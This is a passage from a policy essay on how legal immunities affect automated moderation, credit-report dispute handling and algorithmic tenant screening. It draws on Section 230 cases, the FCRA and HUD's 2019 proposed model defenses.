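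A firm can still be liable under copyright law if it profits directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to stop. Cox avoided this liability because it charged a flat monthly fee, but a video site that sells advertising beside pirated films might not. The decision could also reduce over-removal, since a host at less risk of liability can more safely reject a bad notice, though it can also more safely ignore a good one. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could investigate whether platforms stop complying, and could make some of the conditions mandatory if they do. The YouTube and Google figures for 2025 predate the ruling, so they don't show how platforms will respond.

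### Whether Section 230 encouraged moderation or weakened it

Section 230's defenders argue that large-scale moderation would be impossible without it. Under the Prodigy rule, a platform could avoid liability only by reviewing everything strictly or reviewing nothing. Immunity lets a platform remove what it finds without becoming liable for what it misses. Large platforms use software to remove a great deal of insulting, violent or sexual material that the law allows them to leave up.

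Section 230 immunity permits platforms to moderate, but whether they do depends on their users, advertisers and owners. In January 2025 Meta said that between one and two in ten of its removals may have been mistakes, and that it would stop using automated scanning to look for less serious violations. Fewer mistaken removals may well be an improvement, but the change did not affect Meta's immunity, and would not have done so even if Meta had made it only to save money.

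Critics point to platforms that did little after specific warnings. Matthew Herrick sued the dating app Grindr after a former boyfriend used fake profiles to send more than a thousand men to Herrick's home and workplace. Herrick said Grindr had answered repeated complaints only with an automated form response. In 2019 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 barred most of the claims. Economic models would predict this sort of neglect, since investigating each complaint costs money and the victim bears the harm. But a lawsuit like this doesn't show how common such neglect is, or how many platforms act on complaints that the law lets them ignore.

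A more troubling case is Backpage, a classified advertising site. A Senate investigation reported in 2017 that Backpage had used a filter to delete words such as "lolita" and "teenage" from sex advertisements before publishing them. The filter hid signs of child trafficking instead of keeping the advertisements off the site. In 2016, before this came out, an appeals court had relied on Section 230 to dismiss a lawsuit by trafficking victims against the company. An unconditional shield can therefore protect bad moderation as well as good until someone proves that the platform itself took part in the wrongdoing.

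### The proposal to require reasonable steps

In *The Internet Will Not Break* (2017), the law professor Danielle Citron and the legal writer Benjamin Wittes proposed that a platform keep its immunity only if it took reasonable steps to prevent or address unlawful uses of its service. A court would look at the platform's general practices, so the platform would not lose its immunity over one missed post. The steps required could depend on the size of the service and the kind of harm. A large social network might need trained reviewers and a working complaints system, while a small blog might only need to check its email for complaints.

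This would remove the main defect of the Prodigy rule, because moderating would help a platform's defense instead of harming it. Platforms also would not have to remove every item someone complains about to keep their protection. Grindr would have had to explain why an automated reply was an adequate response to repeated reports of danger.

The main objection to the proposal is that a court can't decide what is reasonable without evidence. Section 230 is valuable to small sites partly because a judge can often dismiss a case before the expensive exchange of documents and testimony begins. If winning at trial would cost a site $300,000, it has good reason to delete a post when someone threatens to sue over it. The proposal could therefore bring back over-removal, even if courts applied the standard perfectly. Large firms could afford the lawyers and the moderation systems, so the condition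 might also protect them from smaller competitors.

Another difficulty is that, under the proposal, courts would consider whether a platform does enough about unlawful material but not whether it removes too much lawful material. A platform could therefore meet the standard with an overly aggressive filter. Courts could also consider mistaken removals when judging what is reasonable, for example by asking whether the platform checks a sample of its removals and has a working appeals process. But this would make the cases even longer and more expensive.

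Experience with removing immunity gives some support to these worries. In 2018 Congress limited Section 230 for claims involving sex trafficking. Within days Craigslist closed its personal advertisements in the United States, saying it could not take the risk. In economists' terms, it reduced its activity and not just its carelessness. However, the law did not protect sites that took reasonable steps. A site like Craigslist might have kept its personals open if it had known that a specified amount of checking would protect it from liability.

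### Recommendation algorithms

Platforms also use software to choose what to show people, and courts disagree about whether Section 230 covers those choices. Nylah Anderson, aged ten, died after TikTok's "For You" page allegedly recommended a video of the "Blackout Challenge," in which people choke themselves until they pass out. A trial court dismissed her mother's lawsuit under Section 230, but the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, reinstated it in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). The Third Circuit reasoned that the statute protects platforms only from lawsuits over other people's speech. The Supreme Court had recently said that platforms engage in their own protected speech when they curate what users see, so the Third Circuit concluded that TikTok's recommendation was its own speech and that Section 230 didn't cover it.

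The ruling suggested that TikTok might have had a better defense if Nylah had found the video by searching for it. A platform therefore faces more liability for recommending a video to a child than for storing it. This gives the platform a reason to check what its recommendation system promotes, which is a much smaller task than checking everything users upload.

But the Third Circuit's reasoning in *Anderson v. TikTok* may go too far. Nearly every decision about how to arrange posts is a kind of curation, including using an algorithm to demote dangerous videos. If that makes a platform responsible for the content that remains, moderation again exposes it to liability, as in *Prodigy*. *Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit* (Goldman, 2024) makes the objection bluntly in its title. Even McBrien (2024), who agrees with the result, doubts the court's reasoning in *In Anderson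 v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning*. Under a narrower approach, courts would ask whether the lawsuit concerns harm from the platform's own design, without treating every act of curation as speech that forfeits the shield.

Other courts have not followed *Anderson*. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the federal appeals court that decided *Zeran* ruled that Section 230 barred a claim that Facebook's algorithm had helped radicalize the man who murdered nine people at a Black church in Charleston. The court treated arranging other people's posts as part of publishing them. Section 230 can therefore shield the same recommendation system in one part of the country but not in another.

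In August 2026 another federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, weakened Section 230 in a different way. Meta had tried to appeal a refusal to dismiss claims that its products addict young people. The court said it could not hear the appeal yet because Section 230 is a defense to liability, not immunity from a lawsuit (Law360, *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*). The court did not decide whether Section 230 covers the claims, and about 2,400 lawsuits could proceed (Stanciuc, 2026, *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*).

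Platforms can still ask a trial judge to dismiss a case early, but if the judge refuses, they may have to go through the whole case before appealing. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, argues that this will burden small services as well as large ones. The cost of litigation gives even a platform that would eventually win another reason to remove whatever might lead to a lawsuit.

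### Text written by AI

Section 230 covers information provided by someone else, and under the statute, anyone partly responsible for creating information counts as providing it. A chatbot's developer seems at least partly responsible for a sentence nobody had written before. The argument for protection is that the system only rearranges other people's text in response to a user's request, much as a search engine extracts a snippet. This is plausible when the output closely follows a source, but not when the system invents an accusation. In a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated material would fall outside the section. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, the two lawmakers who wrote it, have said the same.

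Early cases did little to settle whether Section 230 covers chatbot output. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the host was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI under ordinary defamation law, without relying on Section 230. The judge noted that OpenAI had warned users about errors and worked to reduce them, and that the journalist had not believed the accusation. A developer can therefore win some of these cases without a special shield, partly by taking care.

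If courts exclude AI output from Section 230's protection, the law would discourage platforms from delegating writing to AI. A search engine would be protected when it links to someone else's libel but not when its own AI summary repeats it, so it would have more reason to check the summary. Section 230 would still protect a platform that used AI to decide which posts to remove. This difference in protection could remain unless Congress passes one of the bills written specifically for AI.

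### Repeal and replacement

Members of both parties in Congress want to end Section 230 in its present form. In December 2025, a group led by Senators Lindsey Graham and Dick Durbin introduced a bill that would repeal it two years after enactment. The delay is meant to force platforms to negotiate over a replacement. If no replacement passed, courts would decide how far the old rules about publishers and bookshops apply to modern platforms, and some might bring back liability on notice.

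Section 230 was still in force in August 2026, when Techdirt complained in *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) that courts had been steadily narrowing it while Congress debated. In June the House had passed a package of online safety rules for young people by 267 votes to 117. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* that the package left out a duty of care that senators consider essential. Such a duty would resemble Citron and Wittes's condition, except that platforms would have to meet it whether or not they wanted a shield.

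Congress has extended the notice model beyond copyright. The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove sexual images published without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. Speed matters because these images can spread quickly and do lasting harm. But the law protects a platform that removes an image in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful, and it gives the person who posted it no counter-notice procedure. Because the law penalizes platforms only for removing too little, a platform that receives many requests has the same reason as a copyright host to automate removal without checking each request.

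## Credit reporting: limited immunity and automated dispute handling

The three largest US credit reporting agencies, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, collect records of how most American adults pay their debts and sell them to lenders, landlords and employers. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 shields the agencies from some lawsuits but also requires them to investigate disputes. An agency usually asks the lender that supplied the disputed entry whether it is correct and accepts the reply, whereas a copyright host usually responds to a complaint by removing the disputed material. Software does most of the agencies' checking, so their record gives some idea of how well a duty to investigate works when the process is largely automated.

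### The bargain in the 1970 Act

Before the Act, people often couldn't find out what an agency had on file about them. Congress gave them a right to see it. Because this would have made the agencies easier to sue, Congress protected them in exchange. Section 1681h(e) of the U.S. Code (2024) bars consumers from suing for defamation, invasion of privacy or negligence over information they learned through the Act's disclosure rules, unless the information was false and supplied with malice or intent to injure. The section also protects the lenders that supply information and the businesses that use it.

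The same Act requires agencies to follow reasonable procedures to make their reports as accurate as possible (15 USC 1681e(b)). When a consumer disputes an entry, they must also conduct a reasonable reinvestigation, normally within 30 days, and correct or delete anything they find to be wrong or can't verify (section 1681i). A consumer can recover actual losses if an agency negligently breaches either duty. For willful breaches, section 1681n allows damages of $100 to $1,000 as an alternative to actual losses, and courts can add punitive damages.

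Agencies received immunity partly in exchange for a duty to reinvestigate disputes, but the immunity is not legally conditional on fulfilling that duty. If an agency ignores a dispute, the consumer still can't bring an ordinary negligence claim under state law, but can sue under the Act. Because the duty carries its own damages, it doesn't depend on another source of liability. In that respect it is sturdier than the copyright safe harbor, which *Cox v. Sony* weakened by reducing the liability that the safe harbor protects against.

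Consumers also lost less from the immunity than its wording suggests. The Act replaced their state-law negligence claim with a federal one, and most state courts had already protected agencies from defamation suits unless they acted with malice.

Lenders have a stronger shield. A consumer can't sue a lender under the Act just for supplying wrong information, because only regulators can enforce that part of the law. Since 1997 lenders have had to investigate disputes that an agency forwards to them, and a consumer can sue a lender that does this badly. A lender therefore faces little risk of a consumer lawsuit over an error that nobody disputes.

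### Protection for reasonable procedures and reasonable readings

A business that turns someone down because of a credit report must tell them so and name the agency that supplied the report. Under section 1681m, the business isn't liable for failing to do so if it proves it had reasonable compliance procedures at the time. The U.S. Code (2023) contains nearly the same defense for businesses that don't disclose that they ordered an investigative report, which draws on interviews with a person's acquaintances.

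This defense gives a firm a reason to check that its letters go out but no reason to check that its decisions are right. A lender that rejects applicants automatically can qualify for it by sending the letters automatically too. The letters are still useful, since some people learn about an error in their file only when a lender turns them down. Most courts have read a 2003 amendment as leaving enforcement of section 1681m to regulators, so the defense now rarely matters in private lawsuits.

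A second protection comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Safeco v. Burr* (2007). The insurer Safeco had not notified new customers who paid more because of their credit reports, since it believed the law required notice only when it raised an existing customer's rate. The Court held that a reckless violation counts as willful, but that Safeco had not been reckless. Its reading of the law was wrong but not objectively unreasonable, because the text was unclear and no appeals court or regulator had given authoritative guidance.

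A firm therefore gets the most protection from *Safeco* when the law is least settled, which is often when the firm adopts a new technology. This protection matters for automated errors because one error may cause thousands of people losses they can't prove, and without a finding of willfulness they can't claim the $100 minimum.

The protection shrinks as courts interpret the law. TransUnion had refused to investigate disputes about "inquiries," the entries that record who has requested a person's credit report, arguing that the inquiries had actually been made. In an early ruling published by FindLaw, a judge called this an "artificially narrow view" of the agency's obligations. In *Norman v. TransUnion, LLC* (2023), the judge let the willfulness claim proceed because TransUnion had not shown that its reading was objectively reasonable. The protection could also grow. The Consumer Financial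 Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator that oversees the agencies, withdrew much of its guidance in 2025, which may make it easier for firms to argue that a doubtful reading was reasonable.

### How a dispute travels through e-OSCAR

The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025) describes how Equifax handles about 765,000 disputes a month. Equifax accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings. A typical dispute over a debt goes through five steps:

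1. The consumer writes to Equifax to explain the error and encloses any evidence.
2. An Equifax employee reduces the letter to one or two numeric codes. The employee can add a short description, but some of these are cryptic or garbled. People who file online choose from a menu that covers less than a quarter of the codes.
3. A system called e-OSCAR, which Equifax owns jointly with three other agencies, sends the lender an automated form with the codes and the consumer's documents.
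4. The lender replies with a two-digit code, which means either that the entry is accurate or that Equifax should change or delete it. The lender has no way to explain how it reached its answer.
5. Equifax keeps, changes or deletes the entry as the lender's reply indicates. In the vast majority of disputes it does not review the reply, even if the consumer's documents contradict it.

Although automation has made some steps worse, it is now easy to send lenders the consumer's documents. Lenders may not read them, but a TransUnion manager testified in *Crane v. Trans Union, LLC* (E.D. Pa. 2003) that the agency's policy at the time was never to send them.

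Equifax presumed that a dispute was frivolous if the consumer had already filed two about the same item within 90 days and had no new information. But it had no adequate way to tell whether the consumer was repeating a bad argument or Equifax had failed to fix a real error. An entry Equifax had deleted could also return if a lender sold the debt, because the software might not match the debt to the old entry when a new collector reported it.

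Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, disputed a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her ex-husband. ProPublica reports that all three agencies told her they had verified the debt was hers. She later sent a letter from the loan's account manager confirming that she wasn't responsible, and TransUnion replied with a postcard saying it did not believe the dispute had come from her.

### *Cushman* and the duty to go beyond the source

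Credit reporting agencies deferred to lenders even before they automated dispute handling. In 1993 someone used Jennifer Cushman's name and social security number to obtain three credit cards, then ran up about $2,400 in debt. When Cushman complained to TransUnion, a clerk phoned two of the card companies and asked whether their records matched the details in her file. The records matched because the thief had used her real details, so TransUnion kept the debts on her report without checking whether both records were wrong, as she claimed.

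TransUnion paid its clerks $7.50 an hour and expected ten investigations an hour, or 75 cents each. In *Cushman v. Trans Union Corp* (1997), the Third Circuit ruled that a jury could find this too little. A reinvestigation had to be more than "merely parroting information received from other sources." An agency's duty to go beyond its source depends on whether it has reason to think the source is unreliable, and on how the cost of checking compares with the possible harm to the consumer.

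The court was willing to assume that an agency may rely on its sources when it first prepares a report, because checking every entry could cost more than it was worth. Once a consumer points to a particular entry, the agency only has to check that one, so a duty to investigate complaints costs much less than a duty to verify every output. But it depends on people noticing errors, and someone who never applies for a loan may have no reason to look at their report.

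The appeals court also sent back the question of whether TransUnion had acted with malice, which would have removed its immunity from Cushman's defamation claim. The court assumed, for this case, that a willful violation of the Act would be enough to show malice. On that assumption, an agency that adopted a cheap procedure in reckless disregard of consumers' rights could lose its immunity. Another appeals court has required stronger proof of malice.

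Consumers still bring claims like Cushman's. In January 2026, Orrick's *District court allows consumer credit reporting lawsuit to proceed* (2026) reported that a federal judge in Illinois had refused to dismiss a consumer's claim that three agencies kept reporting a growing debt after her card issuer had credited the charges back. But a consumer can't win a claim over a poor investigation if the entry was right. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor describes a later Third Circuit decision in which the consumers lost because a reasonable reader would not have found their reports inaccurate or misleading.

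### How many errors remain

The best evidence on accuracy is a 2012 Federal Trade Commission study in which 1,001 consumers reviewed their credit reports with expert help. About 26% found at least one error that could matter to a lender. After disputes, agencies changed at least one report for 21% of participants, and credit scores changed for 13%. For about 5%, the score rose enough to put them in a better risk category, which could mean a cheaper loan. Most errors did not affect what people would pay, but 5% of the 200 million people with credit files would be 10 million.

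The study is less informative about how well agencies handle ordinary disputes, because its participants had help finding errors and other consumers may present their cases less clearly. A changed entry was also not necessarily wrong, since agencies must delete information they can't verify. In a 2015 follow-up, the Commission contacted 121 participants whose disputes had not been fully resolved. Of these, 84 still believed that some of the disputed information was wrong, and 37 had come to accept it, so some of the lenders' answers that consumers had rejected were probably right.

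A 2012 CFPB study found that agencies passed about 85% of disputes to lenders and resolved the rest themselves. According to the CFPB's later order against Equifax, the company sometimes kept errors despite good evidence, and sometimes missed its deadline and deleted entries that the lender had confirmed. Such deletions please the consumer but can mislead the next lender. The CFPB did not estimate how often either kind of mistake occurred. Measuring this would require checking a random sample of completed disputes against the original records.

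The order requires Equifax to evaluate lenders' replies instead of simply adopting them, and to write rules that identify illogical ones, but it does not ban automation or require a person to read every dispute. Equifax must also track how often each lender confirms disputed entries, gives illogical replies, or faces repeat disputes about the same item. These figures could reveal that a lender confirms every disputed entry, which the record of a single dispute could not. They also give Equifax the kind of knowledge about an unreliable source that is a reason to check further under *Cushman*.

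Equifax's $15 million penalty was small for a firm of its size. The CFPB traced the problems to October 2017. If Equifax received disputes at the current rate from then until the order in January 2025, it received about 67 million, and the penalty was about 22 cents per dispute, less than a third of what TransUnion spent on one phone check in the 1990s.

### Matching people by name alone

TransUnion also sold a product that warned businesses if a customer appeared to be on a US Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and others with whom Americans may not do business. The software compared only first and last names. In *Cortez v. Trans Union, LLC* (2010), the Third Circuit upheld a finding that TransUnion was liable for linking Sandra Cortez to a woman on the list with a similar name but a different date of birth.

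The following year, a car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because TransUnion had flagged his name. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people who had received similar alerts. A jury found that TransUnion had willfully violated the Act and awarded more than $60 million, which an appeals court reduced to about $40 million.

In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that most of these people could not recover damages in federal court for the inaccurate alerts. TransUnion had sent businesses misleading reports about 1,853 of them, and those people could sue. The other 6,332 had alerts in TransUnion's internal files that no business had seen during the period in question, which the Court held was not a concrete harm. Some of them might still be able to sue in state court, where the federal requirement of concrete harm doesn't apply.

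The ruling gives firms less reason to test their software for errors before those errors hurt someone. A firm that runs bad matching software over millions of files will owe federal damages mainly for the matches it sends out. This is defensible as compensation, since an alert that no one sees doesn't harm its subject.

TransUnion could have compared birth dates automatically at little expense, so the cost of checking can't explain the failure. A better explanation is that its business customers cared more about missed matches than false ones. A business that deals with someone on the list risks a heavy penalty, whereas a false alarm mostly harms the person turned away.

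### Whether immunity or cost explains the automation

The immunity in section 1681h(e) probably explains little of the automation on its own. It had been in force for 24 years when TransUnion's clerk phoned about Cushman's cards, so it didn't make agencies automate before the technology was cheap. The clerk was already checking disputes by asking the lender, which was never a good test, and e-OSCAR mostly made that faster.

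Cost and scale explain more. According to ProPublica, TransUnion had 171 workers responding to disputes about 38 million items in 2021. If each worked 2,000 hours a year and they handled every item without software, they would have had about 32 seconds per item, compared with the six minutes that TransUnion allowed in the 1990s. TransUnion says it has since hired more staff. Giving every item six minutes again would take about 1,900 people. Employing that many would be expensive but possible, so TransUnion chooses how many workers to have based partly on what it expects its mistakes to cost.

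Suppose a closer look at a dispute costs an agency $5, one look in 50 corrects an error, and each of those errors would have cost the consumer $1,000. The closer look saves consumers $20 on average. An agency that pays for a fraction *b* of their losses saves only $20*b*, so it takes the closer look only if *b* is above one quarter. Most people with an error never sue, and those who do may struggle to prove what it cost them, so *b* may be well below one quarter. Repealing the immunity would raise *b* somewhat, mainly by allowing more defamation suits, but wouldn't make people more likely to notice errors.

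Competition gives credit reporting agencies little additional incentive to correct errors, because their main customers are lenders and consumers can't take their files elsewhere. Lenders have some reason to want accurate reports, since they lose business when they reject people who would repay. But they may care more about identifying people who won't repay, and they have to spend their own money whenever an agency asks them to recheck disputed information.

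Two comparisons could help separate these explanations. Congress could lift the immunity for one kind of entry, such as debts from identity theft, but not for others. If the immunity matters, agencies should then examine disputes over those entries more closely than similar disputes, even though the agencies' scale and technology would be the same for both. Researchers could also compare the large agencies with small specialist ones, which have the same immunity but receive far fewer disputes. If the small ones read consumers' documents and question lenders' replies, scale is the likelier explanation.

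### What happened when enforcement weakened

The closest thing to such a comparison involves enforcement rather than immunity. The CFPB forwards consumers' complaints to the agencies and publishes how they respond. An agency can close a complaint with relief, such as a corrected report, or with an explanation. ProPublica found that under the Biden administration, when the CFPB was pressing the agencies to improve, relief rates rose to about ten times their 2020 level. In February 2025 the new administration ordered the CFPB to stop nearly all its work. The table shows ProPublica's findings for each agency.

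| Agency | Position with the CFPB | Relief for consumers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Equifax | Under a binding order from January 2025 | No decline like the others' |
| TransUnion | Planned order over disputes never brought | About half as frequent by October |
| Experian | CFPB lawsuit filed in January 2025, still active | Below 1% of complaints, from nearly 20% in 2024 |

All three agencies have the same immunity, so immunity can't explain the difference. The pattern suggests that agencies help consumers more when a regulator might punish them for not doing so.

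The credit reporting agencies say that many complaints are illegitimate and come from credit repair firms, which charge people to challenge even accurate entries. Some evidence supports this. Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026) reports that monthly credit reporting complaints rose from about 70,000 in January 2023 to more than 460,000 in October 2025. Berry's *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (2026) reports that the CFPB received 6.6 million complaints of all kinds in 2025, up from 3.2 million in 2024, and that it blames credit repair firms and social media influencers for abusing the system.

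An increase in groundless complaints could explain TransUnion's figures but not Experian's. If an agency's complaints doubled and every additional one was groundless, a relief rate of 20% would fall to 10%, not to below 1%. It is also unclear why such an increase would not have affected Equifax. TransUnion says it changed how it handles complaints from third parties, which may account for part of its decline.

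Relief fell furthest at Experian, the one agency the CFPB was still suing, which is also hard to explain by liability alone. A lawsuit over past disputes may do less to change current conduct than an order that requires continuing compliance. But Equifax's order didn't specifically mention complaints made through the CFPB, so its effect on them would have been indirect. A higher relief rate also doesn't necessarily mean more accurate reports, since an agency could raise its rate by deleting whatever people complained about.

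### Who enforces the Act now

The CFPB has largely stopped bringing new cases. *The Trump Administration's Plan for Protecting Consumers?* (Kroll, 2026) reports that, as of August 2026, the agency had brought one enforcement action since President Trump returned to office, with a penalty of $1. The agency also released TransUnion early from a separate order about credit freezes (*CFPB makes early exit from consent order against TransUnion*, American Banker). Its suit against Experian was still in the evidence-gathering stage in mid-2026, according to the CFPB's *Experian Information Solutions, Inc* page. The suit accuses Experian of much the same deference to lenders that the CFPB found at Equifax. Experian denies the allegations.

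Private lawsuits have become more important. Consumer protection suits in federal court reached a ten-year high in 2025, partly because of credit reporting disputes, according to Law360's *FCRA, TCPA Drive Consumer Protection Suits To 10-Year High*. These suits can cost a credit reporting agency more than a regulator's penalty. For about three weeks in 2022, a coding error at Equifax produced wrong credit scores, including scores at least 10 points too low for more than 600,000 people. The CFPB's $15 million penalty covered both this error and the handling of disputes. KIRO 7's *Equifax agrees to proposed $100 million settlement over credit score errors* (2026) reports that Equifax has agreed to pay consumers $100 million over inaccurate scores, while denying wrongdoing.

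Private lawsuits may work better against coding errors than against bad reinvestigations. One mistake in the code affects many people in the same way, so they can sue together. Disputes differ in their facts, and each consumer may have to prove that a particular entry was wrong and that a closer look would have revealed it. A regulator that can inspect the whole process has an advantage in these cases that private lawsuits can't easily match.

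### Data sellers and hiring scores

Some firms that sell information about people argue that the Act doesn't apply to them, or that another shield protects them from it. In *Henderson v. Source for Public Data* (2022), consumers sued a company that sold background reports compiled from court and other public records. They said it had replaced the details of criminal charges with its own misleading summaries and had not given them the disclosures the Act requires. The company argued that Section 230 protected it because others had supplied the information.

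The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the case proceed. It held that Section 230 did not apply to claims that the company failed to give people copies of their files, because those claims did not treat it as a publisher. Claims about inaccurate reports could also proceed because, if the allegations were true, the company had helped create the inaccuracies. The court ruled on the pleadings and did not decide whether the allegations were true.

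This reasoning may leave a gap, because a seller that copies a mistaken court record unchanged has a better argument for Section 230 protection than one that rewrites it. Under *Cushman*, however, repeating a source may not be enough once someone disputes the information. A seller that uses AI to summarize records would be in a weaker position under *Henderson*, since the summary would be partly the seller's own work. The seller would therefore have more reason to check the summaries than the underlying records.

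Eightfold AI sells software that rates job applicants for large employers. Towards Justice's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, filed in January 2026, alleges that its scores, which run from 0 to 5, are consumer reports under the Act. If so, applicants would have a right to see and dispute them. The plaintiffs say that Eightfold compiles data from sources such as social media profiles, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026).

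Eightfold replies that it only supplies software that employers use to analyze information for internal purposes, as MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) reports. The case has moved to federal court, and Mills's *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (2026) still described it as open in October. If Eightfold wins on this point, employers could avoid the Act's notices and disputes by buying a score as software instead of as a report. If it loses, it would take on the duties of a credit reporting agency but also gain the immunity.

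Such scores would be harder to reinvestigate than debts. An applicant could correct a wrong job title with proof from a former employer. But Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) notes that the software also allegedly labels people with terms such as "team player" or "introvert." No lender or court clerk can confirm a label like that. Rerunning the model on the same data would probably return the same answer, so a useful check would need outside evidence, such as how well people with that label had done the job.

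## Housing: the proposed defenses for algorithmic models

Landlords also buy scores from tenant-screening companies, which can combine an applicant's credit history, eviction records and other data into one number. The landlord can then reject anyone whose number is too low. In 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed that a landlord accused of discriminating through such a model could defeat the claim by showing that another company was responsible for the model. The proposal never took effect, so it provides no evidence of how landlords would have behaved. But its text shows how a shield can encourage operators to delegate decisions while giving them little reason to examine the models they use.

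### Discrimination without intent

The Fair Housing Act of 1968 bans discrimination in selling, renting or financing homes because of race, color, religion, sex, disability, family status or national origin. Under disparate impact doctrine, a practice can be illegal if it harms a protected group without justification, even if nobody intended the harm. A landlord who rejects everyone with a credit score below 650 may never think about race, but the practice could exclude a much larger share of Black applicants than of white ones.

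HUD adopted a three-step test for such claims in 2013, which HUD (2019) summarizes:

1. The plaintiff proves that a practice causes, or predictably will cause, a discriminatory effect.
2. The defendant proves that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory interest.
3. The plaintiff can still win by proving that another practice would serve that interest with a less discriminatory effect.

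The third step gives a landlord a reason to compare screening methods. A careful landlord will want to learn, before a plaintiff does, whether screening on past rent payments predicts missed rent as well as screening on old credit card debt and excludes fewer Black applicants.

In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court confirmed that people can bring disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, but stressed that these claims have limits. A plaintiff must show a statistical disparity and identify a policy that caused it, so that defendants aren't liable for disparities they did not create. The Court worried that landlords and developers might otherwise adopt racial quotas to avoid lawsuits. It mentioned HUD's 2013 test without relying on it, and people have argued ever since about whether the test respects these limits.

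### The three model defenses

HUD's August 2019 proposal would have replaced the 2013 test with one harder for plaintiffs to meet. It also included three defenses for cases where the plaintiff blamed a model, "such as a risk assessment algorithm."

| Defense | What the defendant had to show about the model | What it had to show about its own role |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable inputs | No important input is a substitute or close proxy for a protected trait, and the model predicts risk or serves a similar valid purpose | Nothing |
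| Third-party model | A recognized third party that determines industry standards makes, maintains or distributes it | It didn't determine the inputs or methods, and it uses the model as intended |
| Neutral validation | An unbiased third party has found it accurate, statistically sound and free of close proxies | Nothing |

Each of the proposed defenses was a complete defense. A defendant who proved one would have won even if the plaintiff had found a less discriminatory model that worked just as well, so the third step of the 2013 test would no longer have mattered.

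HUD denied that it was creating a special exemption for algorithms and presented each defense as a way to show that the defendant's use of the model had not caused the disparity. That rationale makes some sense for the first and third defenses, which concern what is in the model, but less for the second, because a model excludes the same applicants no matter who built it.

### Why the third-party defense favored delegation

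A landlord using its own scoring formula would have had to defend the inputs or pay for a neutral review, while one who bought a score would only have had to show where it came from and that it was being used as intended. That defense would have applied even if the score was inaccurate or full of close proxies for race.

A landlord could even have lost the defense by improving the model. If a landlord had asked the screening company to count housing vouchers, which are government payments toward a tenant's rent, it would have helped to determine the inputs, and a plaintiff could have argued that the defense no longer applied. HUD also said that a plaintiff could defeat the defense by showing that the landlord's "unique use or misuse" of the model caused the disparity. Unless the vendor intended its customers to review scores, a landlord who sometimes overrode the score would therefore have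 given plaintiffs an argument that they would not have had against a landlord who always followed it. Prodigy faced a similar problem in 1995, when screening its users' posts made it more liable for them.

Another part of the proposal would have made disparities less likely to be discovered. The rules would not have required or encouraged landlords to collect data on race or other protected traits, and courts could not have held the absence of such data against them. There was a sound reason for this, since the Supreme Court had warned against making race a factor in every housing decision. But a landlord with no data, or at least no estimates, can't tell whether a score excludes one group more than another. Under the third-party defense, the landlord would also have had no legal incentive to find out.

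According to HUD (2020), some commenters on the proposal warned that it would encourage companies to use third-party algorithms without testing the results.

### Would suing the maker have been enough?

HUD gave two reasons for the third-party defense. First, a landlord who buys a model may not know which factors it uses, and so may be unable to defend the model even if there is a good reason for using those factors. Second, a successful suit against the model's maker would remove the problem from the whole industry, while one against a landlord would remove the model only from that landlord's buildings.

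These arguments have some merit. The maker can correct a model once for all its customers, and in De Chiara and colleagues' model, developer liability is also better in some circumstances. But protected landlords would have little reason to pay extra for a better model, except to avoid losing good tenants, and landlords with a long queue of applicants lose little when that happens. The maker would then improve the model only if it expected to save enough in damages to cover the cost.

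The 2019 proposal did nothing to ensure this. Commenters asked HUD to clarify that plaintiffs could sue the developer, and some suggested requiring vendors to cover their customers' liability. Others pointed out that a vendor could blame the user for misusing its product. A vendor could also have used the first or third defense itself.

HUD compared the third-party defense to one for defendants who had no choice under the law. The comparison is weak, because a landlord has to obey the law but can choose a different screening company. If landlords are liable for the screening products they buy, vendors have a reason to compete on fairness as well as price.

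The maker also does not control everything that produces a disparity. Landlords who use the SafeRent Score, which runs from 200 to 800, choose the minimum score they will accept. Suppose 90% of white applicants and 85% of Black applicants score above 450, but only 60% and 36% score above 600. Black applicants would pass 94% as often as white applicants with a cut-off of 450, but only 60% as often with a cut-off of 600. The maker could restrict the choice of cut-offs, but a lawsuit over the scoring formula might not change them.

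### Who answers for a tenant's score

Courts have disagreed about whether tenants can sue screening companies. In one case, an apartment manager in Connecticut turned down Mikhail Arroyo after a report from the screening company CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions. The report concerned a shoplifting charge that prosecutors had withdrawn, according to a summary by the legal research service Midpage, and the manager let Arroyo move in about a year later.

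In 2019 a federal judge allowed a Fair Housing Act claim against CoreLogic to proceed, reasoning that otherwise a landlord "could simply use an intermediary" to discriminate on its behalf. HUD's third-party defense would have allowed something very close to this, except that HUD expected the plaintiff to sue the intermediary. But after a trial, the court ruled on July 20, 2023 that the plaintiffs had failed to prove that CoreLogic denied anyone housing or made it unavailable.

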